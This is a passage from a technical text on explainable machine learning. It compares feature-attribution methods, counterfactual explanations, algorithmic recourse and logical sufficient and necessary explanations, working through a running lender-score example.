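| Weight of a coalition | What each slope equals | Lender, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at most one feature is absent, otherwise 0 | The drop when only that feature is removed (*occlusion*) | (2, 2) |
| 1 if at most one feature is present, otherwise 0 | The rise when only that feature is added to the baseline | (0, 0) |
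| The same for every coalition | The *Banzhaf value*, an unweighted average of marginal contributions | (1, 1) |
| Shapley kernel, with its constraints | The Shapley value | (1, 1) |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values always agree for two features but can differ for more. LIME's coefficients for images are Banzhaf values at large bandwidths, which is why they are small for the shape detector that needs five superpixels. Each of the five has a Banzhaf value of 1/16 and a Shapley value of 1/5.

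### Eight methods in one formula

Gradient methods do not switch features on and off, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that several of them fit linear formulas as well. In their framework, *local function approximation*, an explanation is the simple model g in a class G that minimises

E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from a distribution Z.

Here ξ is random noise. Adding it to x, or multiplying x by it, gives a perturbed input. The loss ℓ measures how far apart f and g are at that input. Han and colleagues require the average loss to be 0 exactly when f and g agree on the whole neighbourhood.

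They use two losses. *Squared error* compares the values of f and g. *Gradient matching* takes the squared distance between their slopes with respect to ξ, so it determines g only up to a constant. All eight methods use a linear g:

| Method | Perturbed input | Noise | Loss | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Squared error | (1 + σ², 4) |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Gradient matching | (1 + σ², 4) |
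| Gradient | x + ξ | Normal, σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching | (1, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients | x times ξ | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (2/3, 4/3) |
| Gradient times input | x times ξ | Uniform between a and 1, with a rising to 1 | Gradient matching | (2, 4) |
| LIME | x times ξ | Zeros and ones, exponential kernel | Squared error | (4/3, 4/3) |
| KernelSHAP | x times ξ | Zeros and ones, Shapley kernel | Squared error | (1, 1) |
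| Occlusion | x with one feature set to 0 | A random choice of feature | Squared error | (2, 2) |

C-LIME is the version of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, which uses Gaussian noise. LIME's result assumes an intercept and weights that halve with each removal. Multiplying by noise moves the input towards zero, so the lower five rows assume a baseline of zero. For another baseline x′, the noise must multiply x − x′ instead.

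The match is looser for some methods than the table suggests. An infinite weight cannot be part of a probability distribution, so KernelSHAP needs its two constraints in addition to the noise. Occlusion fits g to the drop in the score instead of the score itself.

Integrated Gradients takes only a few lines to derive. Multiply each feature by its own factor ξi, so that the perturbed input is (ξ1x1, ..., ξdxd), and let g = w1ξ1 + ... + wdξd. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to ξi is xi·∂f/∂xi, while the slope of g is wi. Now set all the factors to the same number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average loss is

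E[ Σ ( xi · ∂f/∂xi(t·x) − wi )² ].

The number with the smallest average squared distance from a random quantity is that quantity's mean, so

wi = xi · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(t·x) dt,

which is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The same argument with additive noise makes wi the average slope over the noisy inputs, as in SmoothGrad.

All the features must share the same t. Han and colleagues define the noise as a single number in their summary of the methods but as a list of numbers in their proof. If each feature had its own independent t, the average would cover the whole rectangle between (0, 0) and the applicant instead of the straight line between them. The result would be (2/3, 1), which sums to 5/3, so completeness would fail.

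On the same finite sample of noisy inputs, matching gradients gives exactly the same attribution as SmoothGrad, while C-LIME, which matches values, only approaches it as the sample grows. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad converged faster.

Treating explanation as function approximation lets practitioners use the usual precautions of machine learning. For example, Han and colleagues recommend fitting g on some perturbations and testing it on others. They knew of no LIME implementation that did this.

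### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear formula that fits a curved model in one neighbourhood will fit badly somewhere else. Han and colleagues make this precise with the distance between f and the class G,

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs z of the loss between f and g at z ].

Here d(f, G) is the worst-case error of the best simple model in G. By the theorem, however well an explanation g* fits f in one neighbourhood of x, its loss reaches at least d(f, G) in another.

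The new neighbourhood in the proof is the line segment from x to the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss of g* on the segment therefore equals its largest loss anywhere, which is at least d(f, G), as it is for every member of G.

Suppose the applicant's income is fixed at 2 and savings s vary from 0 to 2, so that the score is 2s². The straight line with the smallest worst error is 4s − 1, which is off by 1 at s = 0, at s = 2 and at the applicant's own savings, s = 1. With squared error, d(f, G) is therefore 1. The gradient at s = 1 gives the line 4s − 2, whose squared error is at most 0.0004 for savings between 0.9 and 1.1 but 4 at either end of the range.

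The theorem is about using an explanation outside the neighbourhood it was fitted to, so it is no reason to doubt the gradient line as a description of small changes in savings. It bounds only the largest loss on the new segment, not the average, and that segment may extend far from x. The bound applies to one fixed formula, not to a method that refits its formula for each neighbourhood. When f belongs to G, d(f, G) is 0 and the bound is trivial. The theorem therefore does not imply that all methods are equally good. Once the neighbourhood, the loss and the class G are fixed, the best explanation is the one that minimises the loss.

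### Recovering a model that is already simple

Han and colleagues propose *model recovery* as a criterion for choosing between methods. If f is already in G, the method should return f for some setting of the noise. They present this as a sanity check, since there is little reason to trust a method on a network if it misdescribes a linear model.

For f = 3x1 + x2 at the input (2, 1), the methods with additive noise (C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient) return the coefficients, (3, 1). The other five return each coefficient times the feature's value, (6, 1), so they fail the test. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input would pass if their losses compared f and g at the same perturbed input, which amounts to dropping the final multiplication by xi.

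A similar change helps the methods that use zeros and ones, but not for every class of models. Suppose f(x) = sin(πx) and the input is x = 1. Switching the feature on and off evaluates the model only at 1 and 0, where sin(πx) and sin(2πx) are both 0, so no choice of weights can distinguish these two models.

For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive noise or the modified losses. For truly binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For other discrete features, such as number of children, they find that none of the eight methods qualifies and suggest designing a new one with suitable noise.

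This advice suits someone who wants slopes. The result (6, 1) correctly gives how much each feature adds to the score relative to zero, and dividing by the feature values recovers the coefficients unless a value is 0. Model recovery therefore favours methods that report slopes, and a method that fails it may still measure contributions well. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works on complicated models, because the plain gradient passes and still misses saturated features.

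Han and colleagues ran experiments on 2,938 World Health Organization records of life expectancy, with 20 features, and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the models' predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases.

They first computed seven of the methods twice, once with a standard software library and once by minimising the corresponding loss over 1,000 perturbations. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations. On the regression models, SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the coefficients, and the other five recovered the coefficients multiplied by the inputs, as the theory predicts.

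The last experiment changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. The five multiplicative methods identified unimportant features best when the experiment set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did so when it added normal noise. Each group did best on the kind of perturbation it was built from, so the choice of perturbation largely determined which methods scored best.

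The models were probably too simple to separate the methods within each group. On the credit data, the networks classified 75% of test cases correctly and logistic regression 74%, which suggests that the networks' functions had little curvature. All five multiplicative methods give the same answer for an exactly linear model, but they give five different answers for the lender's product.

### What the framework leaves out

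A fit to f depends only on f. The results of DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation also depend on how a network computes f, so these methods are not function approximations in this sense. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the gradients of a network's internal features, because earlier work showed that such maps can be independent of the model.

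Han and colleagues' framework formally requires f and g to take the same inputs. LIME fits it only loosely, as they acknowledge, because LIME's g takes only zeros and ones. The lender's surrogate gives a prediction for "income absent" but none for an income of 1.5, so strictly speaking it approximates v on four coalitions, not f on the original inputs.

The common formula also leaves open the most important decision, which is whether an explanation for the lender's applicant should hold for people with slightly different savings or for people with none. That depends on what the reader wants to know.

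### Other ways to unify the methods

Covert and colleagues build their framework on removing features. They describe each method by how it removes features, which output it examines, and how it summarises the results. The framework covers 26 methods, including some that explain a model's accuracy over a whole dataset and others that select a set of features instead of scoring each one. It excludes gradient methods because they don't remove features. For LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which both frameworks cover, the removal view is more informative because it makes the value function an explicit choice, while the table of eight methods sets absent features to zero.

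Another approach breaks f into the effects of single features and the joint effects of groups, then compares how methods divide the joint effects. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, obtain these effects from a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a sum of products of powers. Their fourteen methods include DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM but not LIME. The lender's model is a single such product, with a value of 2 for the applicant. Shapley values split it equally, Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, and occlusion gives the full 2 to each feature. Because occlusion counts the effect twice, it fails Deng and colleagues' requirement that a method distribute each joint effect exactly once, among the features involved.

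*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) combines this decomposition with the choice of value function. It defines three effects for each feature. The *pure* effect ignores interactions, the *partial* effect is the Shapley value, and the *full* effect includes every interaction in full. In the lender example, these effects are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) respectively. Comparing the three effects reveals interactions that cannot be seen from one list of numbers. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", a sentiment model gave "but" a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because "but" softens "bad". LIME fits this framework only partly, since its weights depend on distance.

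The most general result is more recent. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any attribution that is linear in f and changes only slightly when all of f's outputs change only slightly. They show, from a classical theorem of analysis, that every such attribution is a weighted sum, or integral, of the model's outputs, with positive and negative weights. For the applicant's income, the Shapley value is

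½·f(2, 1) − ½·f(0, 1) + ½·f(2, 0) − ½·f(0, 0) = 1.

Without a complexity penalty, the slopes of a least-squares surrogate have the same form. The plain gradient does not have this form, because a ripple in f can have steep slopes while barely changing f's outputs.

This covers many methods but rules out few, since it allows almost any weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing the weights by first deciding what the attribution should be for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside. They keep linearity as an axiom and drop completeness, which they consider too restrictive. Their theorem narrows the disagreement between methods to which of the model's outputs should count, and with what sign.

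Fumagalli and colleagues exclude counterfactual explanations from their framework. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) includes them alongside attributions and surrogates, but it connects the methods through a shared sequence of steps for producing and communicating an explanation, not through a shared equation. A counterfactual search keeps f fixed and looks for a different input, so it does not fit a simpler function.

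## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A surrogate can get the applicant's own score wrong. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, note that even a surrogate that agrees with the model 99% of the time is misleading for one prediction in a hundred. A counterfactual search avoids this error because it checks its result against the model itself. But the check covers only the input it returns. Usually many inputs have the desired output, and the definition has to pick one of them.

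### The objective and the role of λ

For the lender's model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², the nearest counterfactual solves a constrained problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≥ 4,

where d is the distance. Wachter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for missing a target output y′:

min over x′, max over λ of λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The search adjusts the input while the network's weights stay fixed, the reverse of training, so any optimiser that can train the model can also run the search. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target output y′. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, increase λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to y′. They also start from several random inputs, because a gradient search can get stuck in a local minimum.

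For the applicant at (2, 1), with a target of 4 and the sum of the changes in income and savings as the distance, the results are:

| λ | Best x′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 0.1 | (2, 1.22) | 2.98 |
| 1 | (2, 1.40) | 3.91 |
| 10 | (2, 1.413) | 3.99 |

With a small λ, the objective is lowest when nothing changes. Even with λ = 10, the lender would decline the resulting application. The squared penalty is almost flat near the target, while every further step adds its full length to the distance term, so the optimum always falls slightly short. Setting the target slightly above the threshold fixes this.

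Altmeyer and colleagues multiply the distance, rather than the penalty, by λ. A large λ then keeps x′ close to x, the opposite of its effect in the original, so a reported λ is hard to interpret without the formula.

### Distance decides which features change

Wachter and colleagues recommend the L1 distance, which adds up absolute changes, with each feature divided by its *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

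d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk,

where MADk is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. For incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 17, so the MAD is 1. The standard deviation is about 7, mostly because of the one rich person. Dividing by the MAD makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot between people. One practical problem is that the MAD is 0 when more than half of the people share a value, as with capital gains in census data, and the formula then needs a substitute.

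The results for five students in the law-school experiment show the effect of distance more fully. The dataset records race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search looked for inputs with an average predicted grade. The table follows one feature in each of three searches:

| Student's race and grade average | Race (squared distance, race free) | Grade average (squared distance, race 0 or 1) | Change in test score (L1 with MAD, race 0 or 1) |
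|---|---|---|---|
| White, 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| White, 3.7 | 0.9 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Black, 3.3 | −0.3 | 5.3 | +5.5 |
| Black, 2.4 | −0.4 | 4.8 | +7.3 |
| White, 2.7 | −1.0 | 8.4 | +16.6 |

Counterfactuals found with plain squared (Euclidean) distance gave students a race of 0.9 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. Now the grade averages were unrealistic, at −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade averages span a much smaller range than test scores, so even a large change in a grade average adds little to an unscaled distance. With the scaled L1 distance, the counterfactuals kept every grade average the same and changed the test scores instead.

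Even with scaling, the L1 search returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2 for race when race was free to vary. Only restricting race to 0 or 1 rules these out.

With that restriction, the search changed the race of both black students but not of any white student. Wachter and colleagues warn that a protected attribute may still have affected the decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

For the lender, let one unit of savings cost as much as w units of income. An input that just reaches the threshold has x1 = 4/x2², so raising income and savings to that point costs

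4/x2² − 2 + w·(x2 − 1).

The derivative is 0 at savings of x2 = 2/∛w. This is a possible answer only if x2 lies between 1, the applicant's present level, and √2, where savings alone are enough, so w must be between 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and 8.

| w | Nearest approved input | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (and up to 2.83) | (2, √2) | Savings |
| 4 | (2.52, 1.26) | Both |
| 6 | (3.30, 1.10) | Both |
| 8 or more | (4, 1) | Income |

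The search starts to change income as well as savings when w reaches 2.83. The gradient at the applicant is (1, 4), which suggests that savings are more efficient to change whenever w is below 4, but the slopes change on the way to the threshold.

The choice of distance affects a counterfactual much as the choice of baseline affects an attribution. A baseline of (2, 0) gives all the credit to savings, and a baseline of (0, 1) gives it all to income. Similarly, w determines whether the recommended change is to savings or to income. The MAD formula sets w to the MAD of income divided by the MAD of savings, so two lenders with the same model but different customers could give the same applicant different counterfactuals.

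The counterfactual also depends on the form of the distance. With income and savings weighted equally, Euclidean distance gives about (2.12, 1.37), which changes income slightly and savings more, whereas L1 distance changes only savings.

### Strong and weak counterfactuals

A *strong* counterfactual is provably the nearest input with the desired output, while a *weak* counterfactual is any input with that output. If (2, √2) is a strong counterfactual at unit costs, the lender declines everyone whose income and savings differ from the applicant's by less than 0.41 in total. A weak counterfactual at (2, √2) shows only that the lender approves that one point.

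Most software returns weak counterfactuals. In their survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note that popular gradient-based and evolutionary methods usually find an input with the right output but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. A local search is enough for the lender because the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved applicants contains only approved applicants. The approved region of a neural network is generally not convex.

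For some models, an exact search is easy. A single decision tree has a limited number of leaves, so a program can find the nearest point in each approving leaf and keep the closest. For a linear score over yes-or-no features, it can flip the features with the largest gains first until the score passes the threshold. For many other models, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

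| Model | Finding a nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, linear classifier | Polynomial time |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Polynomial time with Euclidean distance on continuous features; NP-complete with L1 distance or yes-or-no features |
| ReLU network, sum of trees, ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-hard |

Artelt and colleagues also prove that the penalised objective is hard to approximate in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^{p(n)} of the optimum, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary inputs.

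The proofs start from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A small network can encode the formula by reaching the target output only when the network's inputs satisfy the formula. Even a very poor approximation would then reveal whether a satisfying assignment exists.

These hardness results are less serious for a lender than they sound, because they describe worst cases and a lender's records usually contain approved customers, each of whom is a weak counterfactual that requires no extra computation. Karimi and colleagues also list methods that use integer-programming or logic solvers. Some of these guarantee how close the counterfactual is to the original input, although their running time can grow sharply for large models. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one, and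 studying average cases. Nearly all of the hardness results assume discrete features, so how hard the problem is for continuous features is largely unknown.

### Sparsity, plausibility, actionability and diversity

The nearest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. Researchers therefore add requirements, either as constraints, which the result must meet, or as penalty terms, which the search can trade off against each other. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) adds a penalty for missing the target to weighted terms for distance, sparsity, plausibility and diversity. The result therefore also depends on the four weights the user picks.

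*Sparsity* means changing few features. Sanderson and colleagues count the features that change by at least a small amount ε. This count has a slope of 0 except where it jumps between whole numbers, so it gives a gradient search no direction to follow, though it can affect whether the program accepts a result or tries again. The L1 distance encourages sparsity more smoothly but does not guarantee it, as the lender's results for w = 4 and w = 6 show. For w = 4, requiring a single change raises the cost from 1.56 to 1.66.

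*Plausibility* means that the counterfactual resembles real data. Sanderson and colleagues measure the average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours in the dataset. Other methods search only among inputs that a generative model can produce. If none of the lender's customers has savings above 1.2, then (2, √2) is implausible, and the nearest plausible approval at unit costs is (2.78, 1.2), more than twice as far away. Requiring plausibility can also make the search harder. For linear classifiers, finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time without this requirement, but is NP-complete if a neural network determines which inputs are plausible.

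*Actionability* means changing only what the person can change. The program can hold race fixed, let age increase but not decrease, or restrict income to a range. If the applicant cannot save more, the nearest approval moves from (2, √2) to (4, 1), about five times as far at unit costs. An applicant who has no savings and cannot save has no counterfactual, because the score is 0 at every income. In an audit, holding race fixed would have hidden how the law-school network uses race.

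Karimi and colleagues distinguish actionability from plausibility with the example of a credit score. A counterfactual that gives the applicant a higher score is plausible, because a similar person with that score may well exist, but the applicant cannot change the score directly.

*Diversity* means offering several different options. Sanderson and colleagues measure the diversity of a set of counterfactuals by the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair is 1/(1 + their distance). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.91 for (2, √2) and (4, 1). The additional options are usually further from the applicant than the nearest one. Each also reveals more of the model, so a lender that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to offer few.

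A penalty may not enforce the intended constraint. For example, *GradCFA* represents a category as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and penalises lists that do not sum to 1. A list with 0.3 for one category and 0.7 for another incurs no penalty because it sums to 1, so this term alone would not prevent the fractional values for race in the law-school experiment.

### Adversarial examples

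An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier assign it a different class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations share the same objective, and an optimiser written for one can be used for the other.

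The smallest change to an image that alters a model's output is typically invisible. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with weight 0.01. Raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 1, and so does raising a single pixel by 100. The Euclidean distance is 1 for the first change and 100 for the second, so minimizing Euclidean distance selects the first, which nobody would see in the picture. The resulting explanation, that ten thousand pixels should each be very slightly brighter, is true but useless.

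Wachter and colleagues propose two ways to separate explanations from attacks. The first is a distance that favours changing few features. This helps with tabular data but is not enough on its own, because one attack they cite fools image classifiers by changing a single pixel. The second is plausibility. They stress that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as a close one, and altered images appear to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded in 2017 that researchers needed better descriptions of that space before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

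Plausibility seems the better test, but it makes the explanation depend on a second model, one of realistic data, which can also be wrong. Adversarial examples are still good evidence about f, so an engineer who wants to know how fragile a classifier is should not filter them out. Making the classifier resist them disadvantages applicants, because its decision then also stays the same when they make small improvements.

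### What a counterfactual leaves out as advice

European law now gives some support to two of the purposes of counterfactuals, understanding a decision and contesting it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what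 extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which describes a counterfactual without using the word. The judgment permits such an explanation but does not require one, and it does not require the counterfactual to be the nearest one or one that the person can act on.

US credit law instead requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that official guidance suggests for finding them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Either average serves as a baseline, so these reasons are closer to attributions than to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is better at showing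 an applicant how to get approved, but it may omit a feature that weighed heavily in the refusal, which the principal reasons are more likely to show.

According to Barocas and colleagues, both kinds of explanation are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook:

- A change in a feature corresponds clearly to an action in the real world.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
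- The explanation does not need to consider decisions in other areas of the person's life.
- The model is stable over time, *monotonic* (more of a good thing never hurts) and limited to two outcomes.

The MAD formula scales changes in savings by how much savings differ between people. It assumes that this reflects how hard it is for one person to save more, but the two are not the same. The lender's score is monotonic, meaning it never falls as income or savings rise, so an applicant who does better than (2, √2) also gets approved. This would not be guaranteed under a model that approved only a middle range of values.

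An action that changes one feature can also change others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who needs a higher income may find a better-paid job, but that resets the length of employment to zero and may lead to another refusal. An applicant who waits for a raise gains on both features, and so needs a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.

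The same thing can happen with the lender's formula. The applicant learns that an income of 4 would be enough and moves to another city for a job that pays exactly that. The move costs 0.3 of their savings, so the new score is 4·0.7² = 1.96, lower than before.

### Recourse as an intervention

Karimi and colleagues replace the search for an input with a search for an action. They need a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each feature from its causes and a term for everything unobserved. An *intervention* sets one or more features to chosen values and lets the equations update whatever depends on them. Recourse is then the cheapest feasible intervention a after which the model approves:

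minimise cost(a) over feasible a, subject to approval of x(a),

where x(a) is the person's complete list of features after the intervention.

In their two-variable example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. A counterfactual search holds the salary fixed and proposes a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so the causal model contains the equation

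balance = 0.3·salary + u,

where u stands for all other influences on the balance. Calculating the effect of a raise to $85,000 takes three steps:

1. Work out u from the applicant's present data: 25,000 − 0.3·75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recompute the balance: 0.3·85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is 85,000 + 5·28,000 = 225,000, so the bank approves. A raise of $10,000 is enough because each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly and $1.50 through savings. Without the causal link, the salary would have to rise by $25,000.

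The new input, ($85,000, $28,000), is further from the applicant than the counterfactual ($75,000, $30,000), but Karimi and colleagues calculate that reaching it takes about half the effort, because the extra savings follow from the raise and do not count as a separate effort. Their calculation divides each change by the feature's range, so it still depends on a common scale taken from data, which Barocas and colleagues question.

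Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that differ between a person and their counterfactual is guaranteed, in general, to produce that counterfactual only if those features affect no others. Otherwise, the person must also hold the affected features in place, which may be difficult or impossible. When a plan copied from a counterfactual works and is feasible, the best intervention never takes more effort than that plan.

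The researchers tested the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months, the counterfactual approach recommended waiting until he was 38. The causal approach recommended applying a year later for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 declined applicants, plans based on counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. The direction of this result follows from the proof, so only the size is informative. The researchers built the causal model by assuming a graph and fitting linear equations to the data, and if that model is wrong, the estimated differences in effort are wrong too.

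A causal model also allows a finer description of what people can change. Race is *immutable*, a bank balance is *actionable*, and a credit score is *mutable but not actionable* because it changes only through other features such as salary or savings. An actionable feature can be changed by more than one type of intervention. Someone who borrows $5,000 from relatives adds to their balance and can keep saving as before, whereas the standard intervention sets the balance to a fixed value and removes its dependence on salary. Karimi and colleagues provide a formula for each type and leave the choice to someone who understands the feature.

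### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

An intervention can win approval without making the person any more able to repay. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three definitions that differ in what the cheapest change must achieve:

| Method | What the person changes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Feature values | The model approves the new input |
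| Causal recourse | Features, with effects on other features | The model approves with probability at least t |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | Features, with effects on other features | The person becomes qualified with probability at least t |

Their example is a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. A master's degree is a *cause* of being qualified, since people learn something by getting one. Activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is an *effect*, because good programmers tend to post more code. Changing either may change the model's prediction, but only the degree makes the applicant a better engineer. Some tools post code automatically every day, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse may well recommend increasing GitHub activity, which is easier than getting a degree. The improvement-focused method recommends only changes to causes.

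The distinction becomes important when the company retrains its model. If many applicants automate their GitHub activity, that activity stops predicting skill, and the next model may ignore it. People who followed the advice then get rejected again. König and colleagues call a recommendation *performatively valid* if everyone who follows it and would then be accepted by the original model is also accepted by the best possible model trained on the new data. This must hold however large the share of applicants who have acted on advice.

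They prove that, if no unobserved factor influences several of the variables at once, this validity can fail in only two ways. The advice may recommend changing an effect, such as GitHub activity, or it may *depend* on an effect even if it recommends changing only causes.

A small example from the paper shows how. Half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unobserved level of autonomy, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and people without one if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

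At first, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts them all. It rejects only people without a degree or GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. Suppose that these people follow the advice and get degrees. Only the 18% (0.10/0.55) with an autonomy above 0.45 are now qualified. When these new degree holders make up a fifth of the training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to 43%. The retrained model rejects all degree holders, including those who had a degree from the start.

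König and colleagues identify two conditions under which it is safe to recommend changes only to causes. One is that the unobserved influences change between applications, as a person's mood might. The other is that these influences stay the same and their combined effect can be inferred equally well from the observed features before and after the change, as in linear models with additive noise. Under either condition, the researchers can guarantee validity for the improvement-focused method but not for the other two.

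They also simulated retraining in five artificial settings and one built from real college-admissions data. A third of the new training data came from people who had acted on recommendations. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance rates for the improvement-focused method did not change in any setting, including some that the theorems do not cover.

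The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, and each setting had only one cause and one effect. The experiments therefore show how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy, but not how often this happens in practice. The improvement-focused method also requires knowing which features are causes, and a lender rarely knows this fully.

Models change for other reasons too, such as new economic conditions or random variation in training. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable because it lies on the boundary. The applicant at (2, √2) scores exactly 4, so any increase in the threshold would lead to another refusal. A robust search requires approval from every model in a set of likely successors. If the threshold might rise to 4.5, the applicant needs savings of 1.5, which raises the cost at unit prices from 0.41 to 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable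 Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to seek lasting recommendations. A safety margin protects against small shifts, but not against a new model that no longer uses the feature the applicant improved.

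## Sufficient and necessary features

A search for the nearest counterfactual returns one input and checks the model's decision only at that input. It does not show which of the applicant's current features guarantee the current decision, or whether the new decision would stay the same if another feature changed. Logical explanations address both points because they apply to every input of a given kind.

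### "Why" and "why not"

Suppose a classifier assigns a class to an input v. A set of features is *sufficient* if the classifier assigns that same class to every input that shares v's values on those features. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its features. It explains why v got its class.

A *contrastive explanation* shows why v did not get another class. It is a set of features that can change the class when they vary and all others stay fixed, and no proper subset of it can do this. Both definitions rule out superfluous features, but neither guarantees the smallest possible set.

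Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use the classifier

κ(x1, x2, x3) = 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3, and 0 otherwise,

at the input (1, 0, 0), which gets class 0. Fixing x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 guarantees class 0 whatever x1 is. Fixing only x2 is not enough, because x3 could be 1, and fixing only x3 is not enough, because x1 and x2 could both be 1. The only abductive explanation is therefore {2, 3}. Changing x2 gives (1, 1, 0) and changing x3 gives (1, 0, 1), both in class 1, so the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}. Changing x1 alone has no effect.

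Each kind of explanation determines the other, a relationship called *hitting-set duality*. A set is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it cannot change the class, which means that it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that do this. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every abductive explanation. At (1, 0, 0), the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, so the only abductive explanation is {2, 3}.

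The input (1, 1, 1) gets class 1 for two separate reasons, so its abductive explanations are {3} and {1, 2}. Changing the class requires changing at least one feature from each set, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Programs use the duality to list all explanations of one kind from those of the other.

These definitions need no baseline, neighbourhood or distance, but the user still has to decide which inputs are possible. Under the lender's formula, x1·x2², the applicant at (2, 1) scores 2 and needs 4. If income and savings can take any non-negative value, raising either one alone could lead to approval. The contrastive explanations are then {income} and {savings}, and only the two features together are sufficient for the refusal. But if income cannot exceed 3, savings of 1 keep the score at 3 or below, so savings alone are sufficient and income appears in neither kind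 of explanation.

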